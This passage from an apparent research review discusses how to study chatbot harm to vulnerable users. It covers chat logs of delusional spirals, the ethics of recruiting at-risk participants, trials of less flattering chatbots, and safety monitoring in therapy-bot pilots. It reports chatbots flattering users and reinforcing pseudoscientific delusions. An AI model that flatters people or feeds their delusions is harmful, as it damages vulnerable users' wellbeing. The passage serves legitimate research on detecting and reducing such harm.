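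Records of real cases can show what these longer exchanges look like. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses about 391,000 messages from 19 people who had been harmed by their chatbot use. About half had developed pseudoscientific theories, for example about faster-than-light travel. The logs could help an evaluator write more realistic simulated users. But because the sample includes only people who were harmed, the logs can't show how common such cases are or which habits distinguish these people from users who weren't harmed.

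### Recruiting people because a chatbot may harm them

No trial published in 2026 appears to have recruited people because the researchers expected a chatbot to harm them. The closest example, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tests a benefit. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a language model screened out those whose answers didn't qualify, leaving people whose beliefs a chatbot could change for the better.

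Ethics probably explains much of this gap. High-risk patients in an enriched drug trial are in danger from their disease, and the drug may help them, whereas in a trial of chatbot harm the treatment itself is the danger and may not benefit participants. The condition that makes some participants eligible may also impair their judgement of the risk. Phang and colleagues believe that researchers should experiment on platform users' emotional well-being only with their informed consent, especially when the researchers are looking for harm.

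Selecting vulnerable users still has an ethical argument in its favor, because it can expose fewer of them to harm. In the earlier example, a warm chatbot personality makes only the loneliest quarter of users lonelier. A trial of all users would give the warm chatbot to 2,800 people, about 700 of them from that quarter. A trial of the loneliest quarter alone would give it to 175 people. This advantage depends on the researchers being right about who is vulnerable, and it is irrelevant if the trial is too dangerous to run in either form.

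Researchers could reduce the danger by testing a protection on vulnerable people who already use a companion chatbot every day. A random half would get a less flattering version, so nobody would use a riskier chatbot than before. Morrin proposes supervised, low-risk experiments along these lines, comparing different levels of flattery or different ways of ending a conversation. Such a trial would show whether the protection helps, but not what happens when a vulnerable person first starts using a chatbot.

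Morrin also proposes that clinicians report suspected cases and invite patients to donate their chat transcripts, ideally linked to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. Researchers could then study harm that has already happened, without having to cause any. Health records and private conversations are very sensitive, so Morrin calls for informed consent, anonymised data and strict limits on access.

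Small trials of therapy chatbots already use safeguards that a trial testing for harm would need. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor conversations, and the system flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up. In the pilot of the wellness chatbot, 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required contacting the participant. A trial of people chosen for their vulnerability would presumably produce more alerts, including more that required action.

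Safeguards also make harm harder to measure. If researchers filter out dangerous replies, step in at the first warning sign and exclude people in crisis, they will underestimate the harm the chatbot would do without those protections. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* cites a hospital pilot that had no incidents but excluded high-risk patients, such as those with active psychosis. The pilot therefore provides no direct evidence about the patients Dohnány and colleagues are most concerned about.
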